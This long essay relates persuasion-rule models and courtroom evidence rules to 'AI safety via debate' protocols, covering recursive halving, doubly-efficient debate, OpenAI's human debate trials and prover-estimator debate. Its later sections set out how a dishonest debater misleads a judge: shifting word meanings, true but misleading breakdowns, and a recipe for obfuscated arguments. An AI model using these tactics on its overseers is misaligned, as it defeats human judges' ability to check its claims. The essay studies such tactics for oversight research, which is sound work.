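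Glazer and Rubinstein do not compare their persuasion rule with the law of evidence. Their later exposition mentions court cases only as an example of debates in which arguments take time. Later writers have come close to making the comparison. Fluet and Lanzi (2021) built an economic model of cross-examination, in which hostile questioning often "makes the truth appear as falsehood". In their model, letting the witness's own side ask further questions on redirect gave the decision maker more information but did not always improve decisions. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* compares trials with debates between AI systems, and notes that humans make the final decision on the facts in both.

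Under both the five-aspect rule and the court rule, the first speaker's choice determines which replies are acceptable, so he has a reason to choose with those replies in mind. Finch's lawyer, for instance, asked Skinner only about his employment and the accident report, presumably because he did not want the jury to hear Skinner's account of the collision at that stage.

The two rules differ most in what happens to a reply that breaks them. Under the optimal table, an unlisted reply loses, and the second speaker has no later turn in which it could count. A lawyer whose question is out of scope can usually present the same evidence later in the trial.

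The table would lose its value if the second speaker could raise any point later and the listener accepted it as a full answer to the opening. The listener would then do no better than with no restriction. Postponing a reply therefore cannot replace disregarding it, unless there is time to hear all the evidence.

Jurors can also infer less from silence when a topic can be postponed. In the model, a second speaker who doesn't show aspect 2 in reply to aspect 1 reveals that he doesn't have it. But in court, a defence lawyer who says nothing about the plaintiff's drinking while questioning the bystander may be saving the topic for his own case, or may expect the judge to stop him. The jury can draw a firmer conclusion only after the defence has presented all its evidence, and by then the order of questions matters much less.

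Defendants who testify are the exception, because the prosecutor has no later opportunity to question them. A narrow limit would therefore be final for him, as it is for the second speaker in the model. Minnesota has dropped the limit in this situation, and vLex recommends loosening it. If the limit were meant to extract information by permanently ruling out some replies, we might expect lawmakers to value it most here.

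The court rule requires a rebuttal on the same subject as the opening, while the optimal table can list replies that have nothing in common with the opening. The model's results don't particularly support restricting replies by subject, since requiring a city from the same region led to seven mistakes rather than three. Both debaters in the model also know the list beforehand, whereas a lawyer may learn what counts as the subject matter only when the judge rules on an objection. For this reason, McCormick complained that lawyers had to worry constantly about "vague and ambiguous restrictions."

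Attacks on credibility have no counterpart in the five-aspect debate, where whatever a debater shows is certainly true. Witnesses can lie or make mistakes, and the judges in *Castor* saw testing their testimony as the whole purpose of cross-examination. A lawyer who gets the bystander to admit that the light was green for the defendant refutes the claim directly. Showing that the bystander had been drinking is a weaker attack, because the light may still have been red.

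Glazer and Rubinstein find a restriction useful because the listener is short of time, while McCormick opposed one because courts are short of time. The two arguments are consistent because looking up a reply in the table takes no effort, whereas lawyers and judges can spend much of a morning on whether drinking belongs to the same subject as a traffic light. Anyone who defends a restriction because time is limited should also count the time needed to enforce it.

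Accuracy is one of the general aims of Rule 611, which tells judges to make questioning "effective for determining the truth". But neither the House nor the Senate committee claimed that the limit in 611(b) leads to fewer wrong verdicts. They defended it as a way to keep trials orderly and predictable. Hinman came closer to an argument about accuracy when he worried that jurors would become confused, but his concern was how well they follow a story. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener has no trouble following the debate, and the restriction helps her because the second speaker's reply reveals something about the evidence he lacks. The court rule's long survival is therefore not evidence for their theory, which also offers little defence of the rule.

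### Rebuttal witnesses and rebuttal experts

Other rules of procedure are closer to the model's restriction on replies. After the defence has presented its case, the plaintiff or prosecutor may call rebuttal witnesses, but their evidence is supposed to answer that case. Judges can refuse evidence that the party should have offered earlier.

*State v. Schober* shows how a specific claim can make rebuttal evidence admissible. The defendant testified on direct examination that "for all practical purposes I do not drink". The prosecution then called two witnesses who said that he had seemed to have been drinking on two earlier occasions. He objected that this was an improper attack on his character, but the Oregon Court of Appeals (1984) allowed the evidence because its purpose was "to contradict his testimony on a specific matter". This is closer to a direct refutation than to a same-subject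 rebuttal. The evidence counts against his claim that he practically never drank, though it does not prove that he had been drinking on the night of his arrest.

A party who waits too long to present evidence can lose the chance to present it. In *Stimpson*, the railway company announced that it had finished presenting its evidence, and Stimpson sent his own witness home. The company then tried to question another witness about new facts. The trial judge refused to allow this, partly because it was too late. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in the same opinion, written by Story, that contains the rule postponing evidence.

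In federal civil cases, each side must disclose its expert witnesses' evidence, normally at least 90 days before the trial. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(a)(2)(D)(ii) gives a party 30 days after the other side's disclosure to disclose evidence "intended solely to contradict or rebut evidence on the same subject matter". The reply must therefore be on the same subject and answer what the other expert said, which are two of the requirements that people often confuse.

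The additional requirement matters when the subject is broad. Suppose the plaintiff in the traffic-light case has an expert who estimates the defendant's speed from skid marks. An expert for the defendant who finds an error in the calculation clearly qualifies for the extra time. Another who reports on the plaintiff's blood alcohol might claim to address the same subject, the cause of the collision. But her report doesn't dispute the speed estimate, so it would be hard to describe as intended *solely* to contradict or rebut that estimate.

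A mistake about this boundary can hurt a party's case. If the report on blood alcohol doesn't qualify as a rebuttal, it is subject to the earlier deadline, which may already have passed. Under Rule 37(c)(1), a party generally can't use evidence it failed to disclose on time, unless the failure was harmless or had a good justification. The defendant might then have to go to trial without that expert, whereas a cross-examiner who strays from the subject can usually call the witness again.

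## Making the second debater point to a disputed step

In the three-claim debate that Glazer and Rubinstein mention, the opener lists three aspects without proof, and the second speaker wins only by proving one of the claims false. The opener can choose three aspects out of five in ten ways, so he has ten possible openings, one for each bare majority, compared with only five in the optimal table.

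### Three claims and one proof

The optimal table gets states {1, 3, 5} and {1, 2} wrong. In {1, 3, 5}, the opener now lists 1, 3 and 5. The second speaker holds only 2 and 4, so he can't refute anything on the list, and the opener wins. In {1, 2}, the opener has to add a false claim to reach three. If he adds aspect 3, the second speaker proves that it favours the second speaker's side and wins. An opener can list three true claims exactly when he has a majority, so the listener makes no mistakes in any state.

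The listener sees one proof when the opener is wrong and none when he is right, whereas with the table she usually sees two. This advantage grows with the number of aspects. With 21 aspects, the opener lists eleven, and the listener still checks at most one proof and makes no mistakes. The rule with seven groups of three, which only lets debaters show true aspects, was wrong about 27 per cent of the time.

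The improvement comes from letting the opener make a false claim, which the second speaker can then refute directly. "Reply on the dimension the opener raised" describes this debate quite well, although it is not an accurate description of the three-mistake theorem.

An opener with a majority had no need to list a false claim, so once the second speaker refutes one of his claims, the listener can be certain that he has no majority. She therefore has no reason to depart from the rule after hearing the debate. Taken literally, the refutation only gives the second speaker one aspect, and the opener would still have a majority in 5 of the 16 states that remain. Glazer and Rubinstein point to related work by Lipman and Seppi (1995), whose debaters can make unproved claims and bring evidence against each other's. In that model, a little evidence is enough to let the listener believe one party unless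 somebody refutes him.

The debate depends heavily on what the second speaker can prove. Suppose he lacks proof of any given aspect one time in five, and the opener doesn't know which proofs are missing. An opener with two aspects then has his one false claim go unrefuted a fifth of the time. Over all 32 states, the expected number of mistakes rises from zero to about 2.2, or to about 5.8 if the opener knows which proofs are missing. All these mistakes favour the opener, because the listener accepts any claim that nobody refutes.

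### Narrowing a dispute by halves

Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal for AI debate on a similar advantage for the truthful side. Their central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The proposal is meant for AI systems that know much more than the human judge. The judge can't check their answers herself, but she may be able to check the one point on which two of them disagree. Dialogue systems were far too weak for this in 2018, so the experiment in the proposal used images.

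In one of their examples, a debate about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater responds to the previous statement instead of making a general case for a destination, and the judge rules on the point where the debate stops.

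In such a debate, a debater only has to find a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving point and one dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one is misleading, a judge may still believe the moving one. They also saw a problem with arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, since an opponent could attack any single piece for being weak. They suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it.

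Suppose, for example, that an account starts at zero and has 1,024 entries. Everyone can look up any entry, but the judge doesn't have time to add them all. The opener says the final balance is £80,000. The correct balance is £79,000, because he added £1,050 for entry 700 instead of £50.

The opponent disputes the total, so the opener has to state the balance at the halfway point, after entry 512. If the opponent accepts this figure, the debate continues on the later half of the entries, and if he rejects it, on the earlier half. The opener then states the balance at the midpoint of the remaining entries.

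| Round | Disputed entries | Opener states the balance after entry | Opponent's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 to 1,024 | 512 | Right |
| 2 | 513 to 1,024 | 768 | Wrong |
| 3 | 513 to 768 | 640 | Right |
| 4 | 641 to 768 | 704 | Wrong |
| 5 | 641 to 704 | 672 | Right |
| 6 | 673 to 704 | 688 | Right |
| 7 | 689 to 704 | 696 | Right |
| 8 | 697 to 704 | 700 | Wrong |
| 9 | 697 to 700 | 698 | Right |
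| 10 | 699 to 700 | 699 | Right |

After ten rounds, only entry 700 is left. The debaters agree on the balance before it but not on the balance after it. The judge adds £50 to the agreed balance and sees that the opener is wrong.

The opener could have lied about other balances along the way, but this would only have changed where the error was. Every disputed stretch begins with a true balance and ends with a false one, so if his figure for the middle is true, the later half contains a false step, and if it is false, the earlier half does. An honest opener is just as safe from a dishonest opponent, because all his balances are true and the last sum comes out right whichever halves the opponent picks.

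Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round, so twenty rounds are enough for more than a million steps. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large number. The opener states the count for the whole range and for half of it, the opponent says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until a single number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality.

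More generally, they prove that a fast judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this result as an analogy, since no real AI system has the unlimited computing power it assumes.

This is a recursive debate, and it restricts replies much more tightly than a same-subject rule would. An opponent who has accepted the balance after entry 512 can no longer win by complaining about entry 300, even though that complaint concerns the same account.

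### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes both the halving method and a more direct one. In the direct version, the opener writes out all 1,024 balances at the start. The opponent names entry 700, and the judge checks only that entry, so one exchange replaces the ten rounds of halving.

The opener has to write much more, but the judge reads only the parts on which the disputed step depends. She may even read less than under halving, where she has to look at every intermediate result the opener states. Each of these results is a single number in the account, but in a large computer program it could be the entire contents of the memory.

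In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how little the judge has to read. Suppose a calculation consists of 1,024 elementary logical operations, each combining two bits. The judge reads ten bits to learn which operation is in dispute, then reads its two inputs and its result, for a total of 13 bits. She can't do much better, because if the answer depends on every one of 1,024 input bits, no debate lets her decide by reading fewer than ten bits.

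"Doubly-efficient" means that honest debaters do only slightly more work than it takes to do the calculation once, and the judge does far less. The honest side can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This guarantee assumes that an honest opponent can find a false step by redoing the work. The assumption fails for the arguments that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses, because finding the false step would take impossibly long.

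An opponent who disputes a step should also commit to accepting the steps before it. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that a lemma on page 1729 is the *first* mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. Alice can't then dispute the theorem, because she has accepted everything before page 1729. Without the word "first", she could reject one statement after another and never reach a point that the judge can check. The judge may still face a step full of unfamiliar terms. Irving and colleagues think that people can sometimes check the logic of such a step without knowing the terms, but they treat this as an open question.

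An opponent who has done the calculation can point the judge straight to a false step, which she would be unlikely to find by checking a few steps at random. If one step among 1,024 is false, 13 random checks would find it only about 1.3 per cent of the time, and she would have to check 922 steps to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

Random checks work much better if a few errors can't change the answer. If at least 5 per cent of the steps must be wrong before the final answer changes, about 45 random checks have a 90 per cent chance of finding an error. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use this robustness to design methods with one AI system and no opponent. They want to avoid debate because it assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Their methods don't cover every calculation. If the answer depends on many human judgements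 and one wrong judgement can change it, then without an opposing debater the judge would have to check every judgement.

### Steps that depend on human judgement

Adding £50 to a balance has one right answer, but many steps in a real argument require judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of an AI system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The system has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, but reasonable people may disagree about which studies those are.

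Irving and colleagues had already noticed that halving fails when steps involve chance. A dishonest opener could choose a slightly convenient outcome at each step. Each step would look plausible by itself, but together they would lead to an extremely unlikely conclusion.

The 2023 method prevents this by not letting the opener choose the outcome. At each step, the opener states how likely a person would be to answer yes, for example 75 per cent for "this study has a clear flaw". The two debaters then each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the numbers and subtract 1 if the total is 1 or more, and the answer is yes if the result is 0.75 or less. As long as one debater picks at random, the other can't influence the answer.

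The opponent can dispute only the stated probability. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), at each step he either accepts the figure and the debate continues, or he stops the debate and asserts that the figure is inaccurate. If he stops it, the judge puts the question to human raters. The opener wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75 per cent, and otherwise the opponent wins.

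This works only if small errors in the stated probabilities don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number *K*. If *K* is 1, shifting every human probability by at most one percentage point shifts the probability of the final answer by less than one point. The number of human judgements then depends on *K*, not on the length of the argument.

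That number is still enormous with the constants in the proof. When *K* is 1, the judge compares the stated probability with the raters' answers to within a sixth of a percentage point, which takes about 20 million judgements. The honest side is then guaranteed to win only 60 per cent of the time, though repeating the debate raises this. The theorem shows that the number of judgements need not grow with the length of the argument, but anyone who wanted to use the method would have to accept much rougher comparisons.

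### Debates that only reveal facts

All the methods above let the opener make a claim that the opponent can show to be false. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies debates in which the debaters can only reveal facts, as in the five-aspect model. Each debater reveals one true feature of the world per turn. The judge updates her belief after each one but ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to show her.

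If each debater has *N* turns and the answer depends on at most *N* features, an honest debater can reveal all of them himself, and the judge gets the answer right. If the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, the judge can end up as wrong as possible.

Kovařík and Carey identify several ways this can happen. Some questions are unfair to one side. If the question is whether all 1,024 entries in an account are genuine, and they are, the honest debater has to reveal every entry, while his opponent only has to avoid helping him. Other debates are unstable. If the question is whether an account has an odd or even number of entries of a certain kind, a single unrevealed entry can reverse the answer. A judge who thinks such entries are rare may be confident after every turn and change her mind each time another one appears. A debater can also waste time by revealing an apparent problem that takes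 the honest side one or more turns to explain away.

The honest debater can solve the first two difficulties by making claims that an opponent can refute. He can say "every entry is genuine", and the opponent then has to name one that isn't. For the question about odd and even, the honest debater can state after each entry whether the count so far is odd or even, and repeatedly halving the list will find any false step. In both cases the judge checks one entry.

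Kovařík and Carey likewise expect high-level claims and commitments to be critical to the success of debate. In their example, two systems disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can look at only one pixel. One says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. They continue until one contradicts its own answer or an earlier statement, or makes a claim about a particular pixel that the judge can check.

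Irving and colleagues played a similar game informally, with people as debaters. A debater could claim that a pixel had a certain colour without revealing it. If the claim was false, the opponent could win by revealing that pixel, so leaving it hidden amounted to admitting that the claim was true. The listener in the five-aspect debate draws the same inference from a missing reply, but in the pixel game the missing reply is a direct refutation.

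Their main experiment measured the effect of making a dishonest debater commit to an answer at the start. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels revealed, the honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time when the dishonest program had to name its digit at the start, and 74.4 per cent when the dishonest program could win with any wrong digit the judge chose. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2 and 59.7 per cent. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so the difference came entirely from the commitment.

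A commitment also helps against impressive nonsense. The slides that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prepared for their 2023 work contain an invented debate in which one debater claims it can reverse the "one-way" function on which Bitcoin relies. It explains its method in made-up jargon that the judge can't follow. Its opponent gets it to say that the method always works, then lists inputs where the opponent predicts it will fail. The judge runs the code on those inputs and it doesn't work, so she can reject the claim without understanding the jargon.

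### The human debates at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems. As Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe, the debaters understood a physics problem well and the judge did not. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one. A typical question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes. (Later experiments have measured accuracy more systematically, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives their mixed outcome in its title.)

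At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters per turn. This did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. In theory, the honest debater could focus on the flaw in the other's argument, but in practice the dishonest debater often evaded the challenge. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both debaters tended to repeat their most persuasive points.

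The team therefore made each round turn on one claim. By the end of 2019, the rules were as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim, and the other defends an objection to it. At the same time, each writes two to four supporting claims. The whole argument, including the claim or objection at the top, may take up 250 characters.
2. Each debater then writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters in total.
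3. Each debater either concedes or challenges every objection to his own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the debaters leave the others behind.
5. The debate ends when it reaches a fixed number of rounds or nobody has challenged an objection. The judge decides mainly on the last round and reads earlier ones only for context. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

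The rules don't specify who chooses which objection goes forward. The team let the dishonest debater choose because they wanted a hard test, so every objection the honest debater raises has to be good enough to win with. In the account example, by contrast, the opponent decides which half to pursue.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a false claim that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater objects to the supporting claim that five of these primes are below 10, since only 2, 3, 5 and 7 are. In the next round, the dishonest debater defends this claim by saying there are two primes between 5 and 10. The honest debater objects that there is only one, which the judge can check in a few seconds.

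It is harder to say what the judge should conclude when a debater concedes an objection. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted the objection, but the team was fairly sure that this was not quite right. A dishonest debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better chance than that, however bad the objection is. The honest debater may then concede a bad objection because contesting it would make him more likely to lose than letting it stand. As in the five-aspect debate, the meaning of a missing reply depends on what each side expects of the others.

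### Words that change their meaning

The stricter format exposed another problem. With only 250 characters, debaters often had to use phrases with more than one reasonable meaning, and the dishonest debater could choose whichever meaning suited him when challenged.

In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the air no longer displaces any, so the total doesn't increase and the water doesn't spill over. The dishonest debater could say he meant the ice alone when the honest debater challenged the claim about displacement, then switch to the ice and the air together when the honest debater challenged the claim about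 spilling.

The same trick can defeat halving. Suppose the opener says the balance after entry 512 is £40,000, and "balance" could include or exclude pending payments. If the earlier half of the calculation is correct on one reading and the later half on the other, he can defend whichever half the opponent attacks. A judge can resolve this ambiguity with one question, but some intermediate results are too large to describe exactly in the space available.

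Barnes and colleagues responded by letting each debater question separate copies of the other. They call this cross-examination, though unlike the rule for witnesses, it serves to establish what an earlier statement meant. An AI system can be restored to the state it was in just after it made a statement. The restored copy has no record of which part of the argument was later attacked, so it can't adjust its answer to the attack. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long, and the debater can show them to the judge as part of an argument.

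In the iceberg case, the honest debater would ask copies whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone. If they usually say yes, he attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they usually say no, he attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If their answers vary, he shows the judge two that conflict. In the prime-number debate, a copy answers that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the claim of two primes is false because only 7 qualifies. Including 5 would make that claim true, but then the dishonest debater would count 5 twice, and the honest one could object to the addition.

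People can't be copied, so the team used substitutes. In one, a debater whose opponent gives an unexpected answer can return to the earlier point, where the opponent confirms what he meant and the debate resumes. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could go back repeatedly. Another version, which the team had not yet tried, uses teams of two. One partner stays out of the room and later answers the question knowing only what happened up to the disputed statement. The other team wins if it can tell that partner's answer from the one given during the debate.

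Commenters on the write-up pointed out that in the team version, a debater who expects to lose could call for this test just to get an even chance of guessing correctly. Barnes and colleagues had their own doubts about training AI systems this way, because copies of a debater have to give matching answers without any private way to coordinate, while remaining unpredictable to an opponent who is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose if they choose different moves, and thought that such a game has no stable solution.

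Catching contradictions is also less useful against a consistent liar. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that many people who successfully judged a language model's claims did so by asking pointed questions until it contradicted itself. It warns that this would probably fail against a skilful deceiver, or against a model whose false beliefs are consistent with each other. Questioning copies has an advantage here because even a consistent answer settles what the claim means. The honest debater can then attack the part of the argument that is false under that meaning, though he still needs to know which part that is and be able to show it to the judge.

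### True statements that mislead

A debater can also mislead the judge without making any false claim for the opponent to refute. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often divided a problem in the wrong way and then made true statements that led to a wrong answer. The honest debater did worse when he could only attack such an argument than when he presented his own.

The three-claim debate avoids this problem because everyone knows that there are five aspects and that three make a majority. Suppose instead that there are eleven and the judge doesn't know it. An opener who holds only four can truthfully list three of them and say that they settle the matter. If the opponent may respond only by refuting one of the three claims, he loses even though he holds seven aspects, because the claims are true and the error is in the step from them to the conclusion.

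The OpenAI rules allow for this in two ways. A debater can object to an argument's overall structure as well as to particular claims, so the opponent could make "three out of eleven is not a majority" the subject of the next round. Both debaters also present their own cases at the same time, so neither decides alone how the judge will approach the problem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) removes much of this dispute by having everyone agree beforehand how answers to smaller questions determine the answer to a larger one. For example, they might agree to accept a claim about social science if most published papers in the area support it. A debater who proposes a breakdown that fails the agreed rule loses immediately. This prevents an opener from passing off three aspects out of eleven as a majority, but the rule can be misleading. Most published papers may share a flaw, and a debater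 who knows this cannot say so once the debate has begun.

Irving and colleagues had a similar worry about questions that require weighing many considerations. They suggested letting one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the considerations add up, like entries in an account. They were unsure whether it would give the right answer when the importance of one consideration depends on the others, because the judge then has to understand how the considerations affect one another before she can tell whether a disputed part matters.

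## When nobody can find the false step

In the account with 1,024 entries, the opponent can redo the addition and see which balances are wrong, so having to name the disputed step doesn't hurt him. But he loses under the same requirement if he knows that the conclusion is false and can't find the error. A dishonest opener can try to cause this, because he decides how to split the question. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often do so, and called it the obfuscated argument problem.

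### An easy question split into hard ones

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody has published a fast method for finding its two factors. Suppose a dishonest opener says that it is prime. He picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, choosing X so that the two claims seem about equally likely.

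The opponent has run the test, so he knows that at least one of the claims is false. If he could reliably say which, he could factor the number. He has to guess which range to challenge, and the opener then splits that range again. Eventually the range is small enough for the judge to search, and it almost certainly contains no factor. She finds that the opener was right about this range and rules for the opener, even though the opening claim is false.

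The judge can't distrust every opener whose opponent says there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. If an honest opener defends the fast test with a long proof, the opponent can reply that one of its steps must be wrong but he doesn't know which. Whether or not the opener is honest, the judge sees a long argument in which every step she checks holds up. Barnes and Christiano thought an honest debater could probably handle this example by explaining that mistakes in such a proof are much easier to find than factors. They worried more about arguments for which no such explanation is available.

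They also give a recipe for building obfuscated arguments, which is easiest to follow in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the opener picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems about 50 per cent likely. He then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. He can split both claims in a similar way, using new unsettled statements, to get four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds, one of 1,024 claims is false. The account also had one false entry in 1,024, but there the opponent could work out which it was.

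Debaters using ordinary language can follow a looser version. The opener looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right, about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong, and would help his case if he could assume it. After many repetitions, either he is defending something true or he has collected enough false assumptions to make his answer easy to defend.

This came up in human debates about physics questions involving an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. They published some of these arguments as trees of claims. There seemed to be no easy way to find the mistake without reading every claim, and at the early branches it was unclear which half contained it. One reader noticed that the honest debater in the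 ball-on-a-string debate had spread his doubts just as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

Honest arguments were hard to defend for a related reason. Two honest trees already had about 30 claims each when less than half of each tree was written out. The largest disagreement at the end of a branch was over a claim that one debater thought nearly certain and another thought 96 per cent likely. Few judges could choose reliably between those estimates, but the difference matters a great deal in a long argument, because 30 independent claims that are each 96 per cent likely have only about a 29 per cent chance of all being true.

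The same reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was of this suspicious kind. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the honest debater's reasons to be hard to defend. For example, a physicist may distrust an approach because it feels messier than ones that worked before, and a judge can't check that feeling step by step. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the flaws in some of these arguments may have been easier to find than they seemed.

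Changing who selects the disputed step did not help much. Under the 2019 rules, the dishonest debater chose which objection went forward. The team considered picking at random which debater would choose, but a dishonest debater could then return to the same question on each of his turns and keep the debate going forever. They therefore required a debater to give up a little of his score to pick the next claim, and the debate ended if neither was willing. This stops the stalling, but an honest debater who doesn't know where the error is still has no claim worth giving up score to pick.

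Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge might be able to trust an argument only if checking randomly chosen steps would expose an error. This works when the argument is short, or when many of its steps must be wrong for it to fail.

### Making the opener find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first published in June 2025 and corrected in July 2026, relieves the opponent of the duty to name a false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls the opener the prover and the opponent the estimator, because the opponent only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is. The debate runs as follows:

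1. The opener answers a yes-or-no question, and the opponent states how likely the answer is to be yes. A random draw with that probability produces a provisional answer, and the opener gets a small reward if it matches his own.
2. The opener says whether the opponent's probability is too high, too low or about right. He also splits the question into sub-claims.
3. The opponent gives probabilities for the sub-claims, and these may depend on one another. He can say, for instance, that two sub-claims are each 50 per cent likely but can't both be true.
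4. Another random draw, using these probabilities, settles the sub-claims provisionally, and together they imply an answer to the question above them. The opener gains if this answer differs from the opponent's earlier probability in the direction he predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The opener picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat the process on it from step 2.
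6. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question herself, and her answer replaces the random draw.

The stakes rise with each round, so an honest opener who catches the opponent late more than makes up for his earlier losses.

Suppose a dishonest opener claims that RSA-2048 is prime. He divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges, each equally likely to contain the smaller factor, and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent replies that exactly one range does, but that he doesn't know which. He therefore gives each range a 99 per cent chance of containing no factor, which is consistent with his view that the number is not prime.

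The opener now has to pick a range and say whether 99 per cent is too low or too high. If he says it is too low, he has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 0.99. If he says it is too high, he has a 1 per cent chance of gaining 0.99 and a 99 per cent chance of losing 0.01. His expected gain is zero either way.

Under the older rules, the opponent chose the point of dispute in a debate like this one, and the opener won if the opponent chose badly. Now the opener chooses, and the opponent "wins if neither player can locate a flaw". Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare the opponent to someone reviewing a program that puts a whole task into one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure it has bugs but unable to point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either.

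If the opener knows where the flaw is, the protocol can reward him for exposing it in his own argument. If he had multiplied the two primes himself, for example, he could pick the range that contains the smaller factor and say that 99 per cent is too high. Irving acknowledged the general problem in the discussion below the post. The protocol assumes that the debaters have similar knowledge and computing power, and a much stronger opener could steer the argument in ways the opponent can't defend against.

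In cases less tidy than the 100 equal ranges, the opponent needs probabilities that the opener can't distinguish from the truth. The paper proves that such probabilities exist and that the opponent can compute them with not much more effort than the opener uses, provided each claim has only a few sub-claims. The proof does not give a practical method, because each step of its construction requires knowing the right answers. Its bound on the opponent's work also grows about eightfold with each additional sub-claim, so ten sub-claims multiply it by over a billion. In practice, the debaters would have to learn good play through training. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this with small language models in *When Debate Fails*, and the honest play that the theory predicts did not emerge.

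### How far small errors can spread

Moving the burden to the opener makes debate harder for honest openers. Suppose a correct argument consists of 20 sub-claims, all true and all necessary. A dishonest opponent says that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. On his account, each sub-claim is 95 per cent likely to be true, and the conclusion is certainly false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only five percentage points out on each sub-claim, so the opener can point to only a small error on any one of them.

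The paper therefore guarantees success for an honest opener only if his argument is stable. In the corrected version, an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims can shift the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times ε. The argument with 20 necessary sub-claims has ρ = 20, because 20 errors of five percentage points can add up to 100. A smaller ρ is better for an honest opener, because an opponent who is wrong about the conclusion must then be wrong by more about some sub-claim, or else give probabilities that visibly contradict his earlier one.

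If an honest opener knows the answers to all his sub-claims and his argument is ρ-stable at each of *d* levels, his expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the opponent does. The opponent can hold a consistently dishonest opener to about zero. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest opener is guaranteed only 1/4,096, while the last round alone can be worth as much as 1, so the difference could take thousands of debates to become noticeable in training.

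An honest opener without a stable argument may fail to establish a correct answer. The opponent can still hold dishonest openers to about zero, so the lack of stability makes the debate less useful but not less safe.

The guarantee against dishonest openers holds on average over many questions. The opponent's probabilities may be far off on a particular question, so the judge can't be sure that the debater with the higher payoff was right about it. But the proof establishes that an opener who maximises his payoff will answer nearly all questions correctly. If stability fails on at most 1 per cent of questions, and the opener lacks some of the answers he needs on at most another 1 per cent, he will be wrong on fewer than 5 per cent. This assumes that training comes very close to an equilibrium in which the opponent responds as well as possible to the opener's strategy.

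The July 2026 version corrects an error in the first preprint and changes the stability condition. The 2025 condition required errors to shrink as they passed from the sub-claims to the conclusion, but it only covered opponents whose estimate for each sub-claim was nearly right regardless of the answers to the earlier ones. An opponent can get around this by linking errors across sub-claims.

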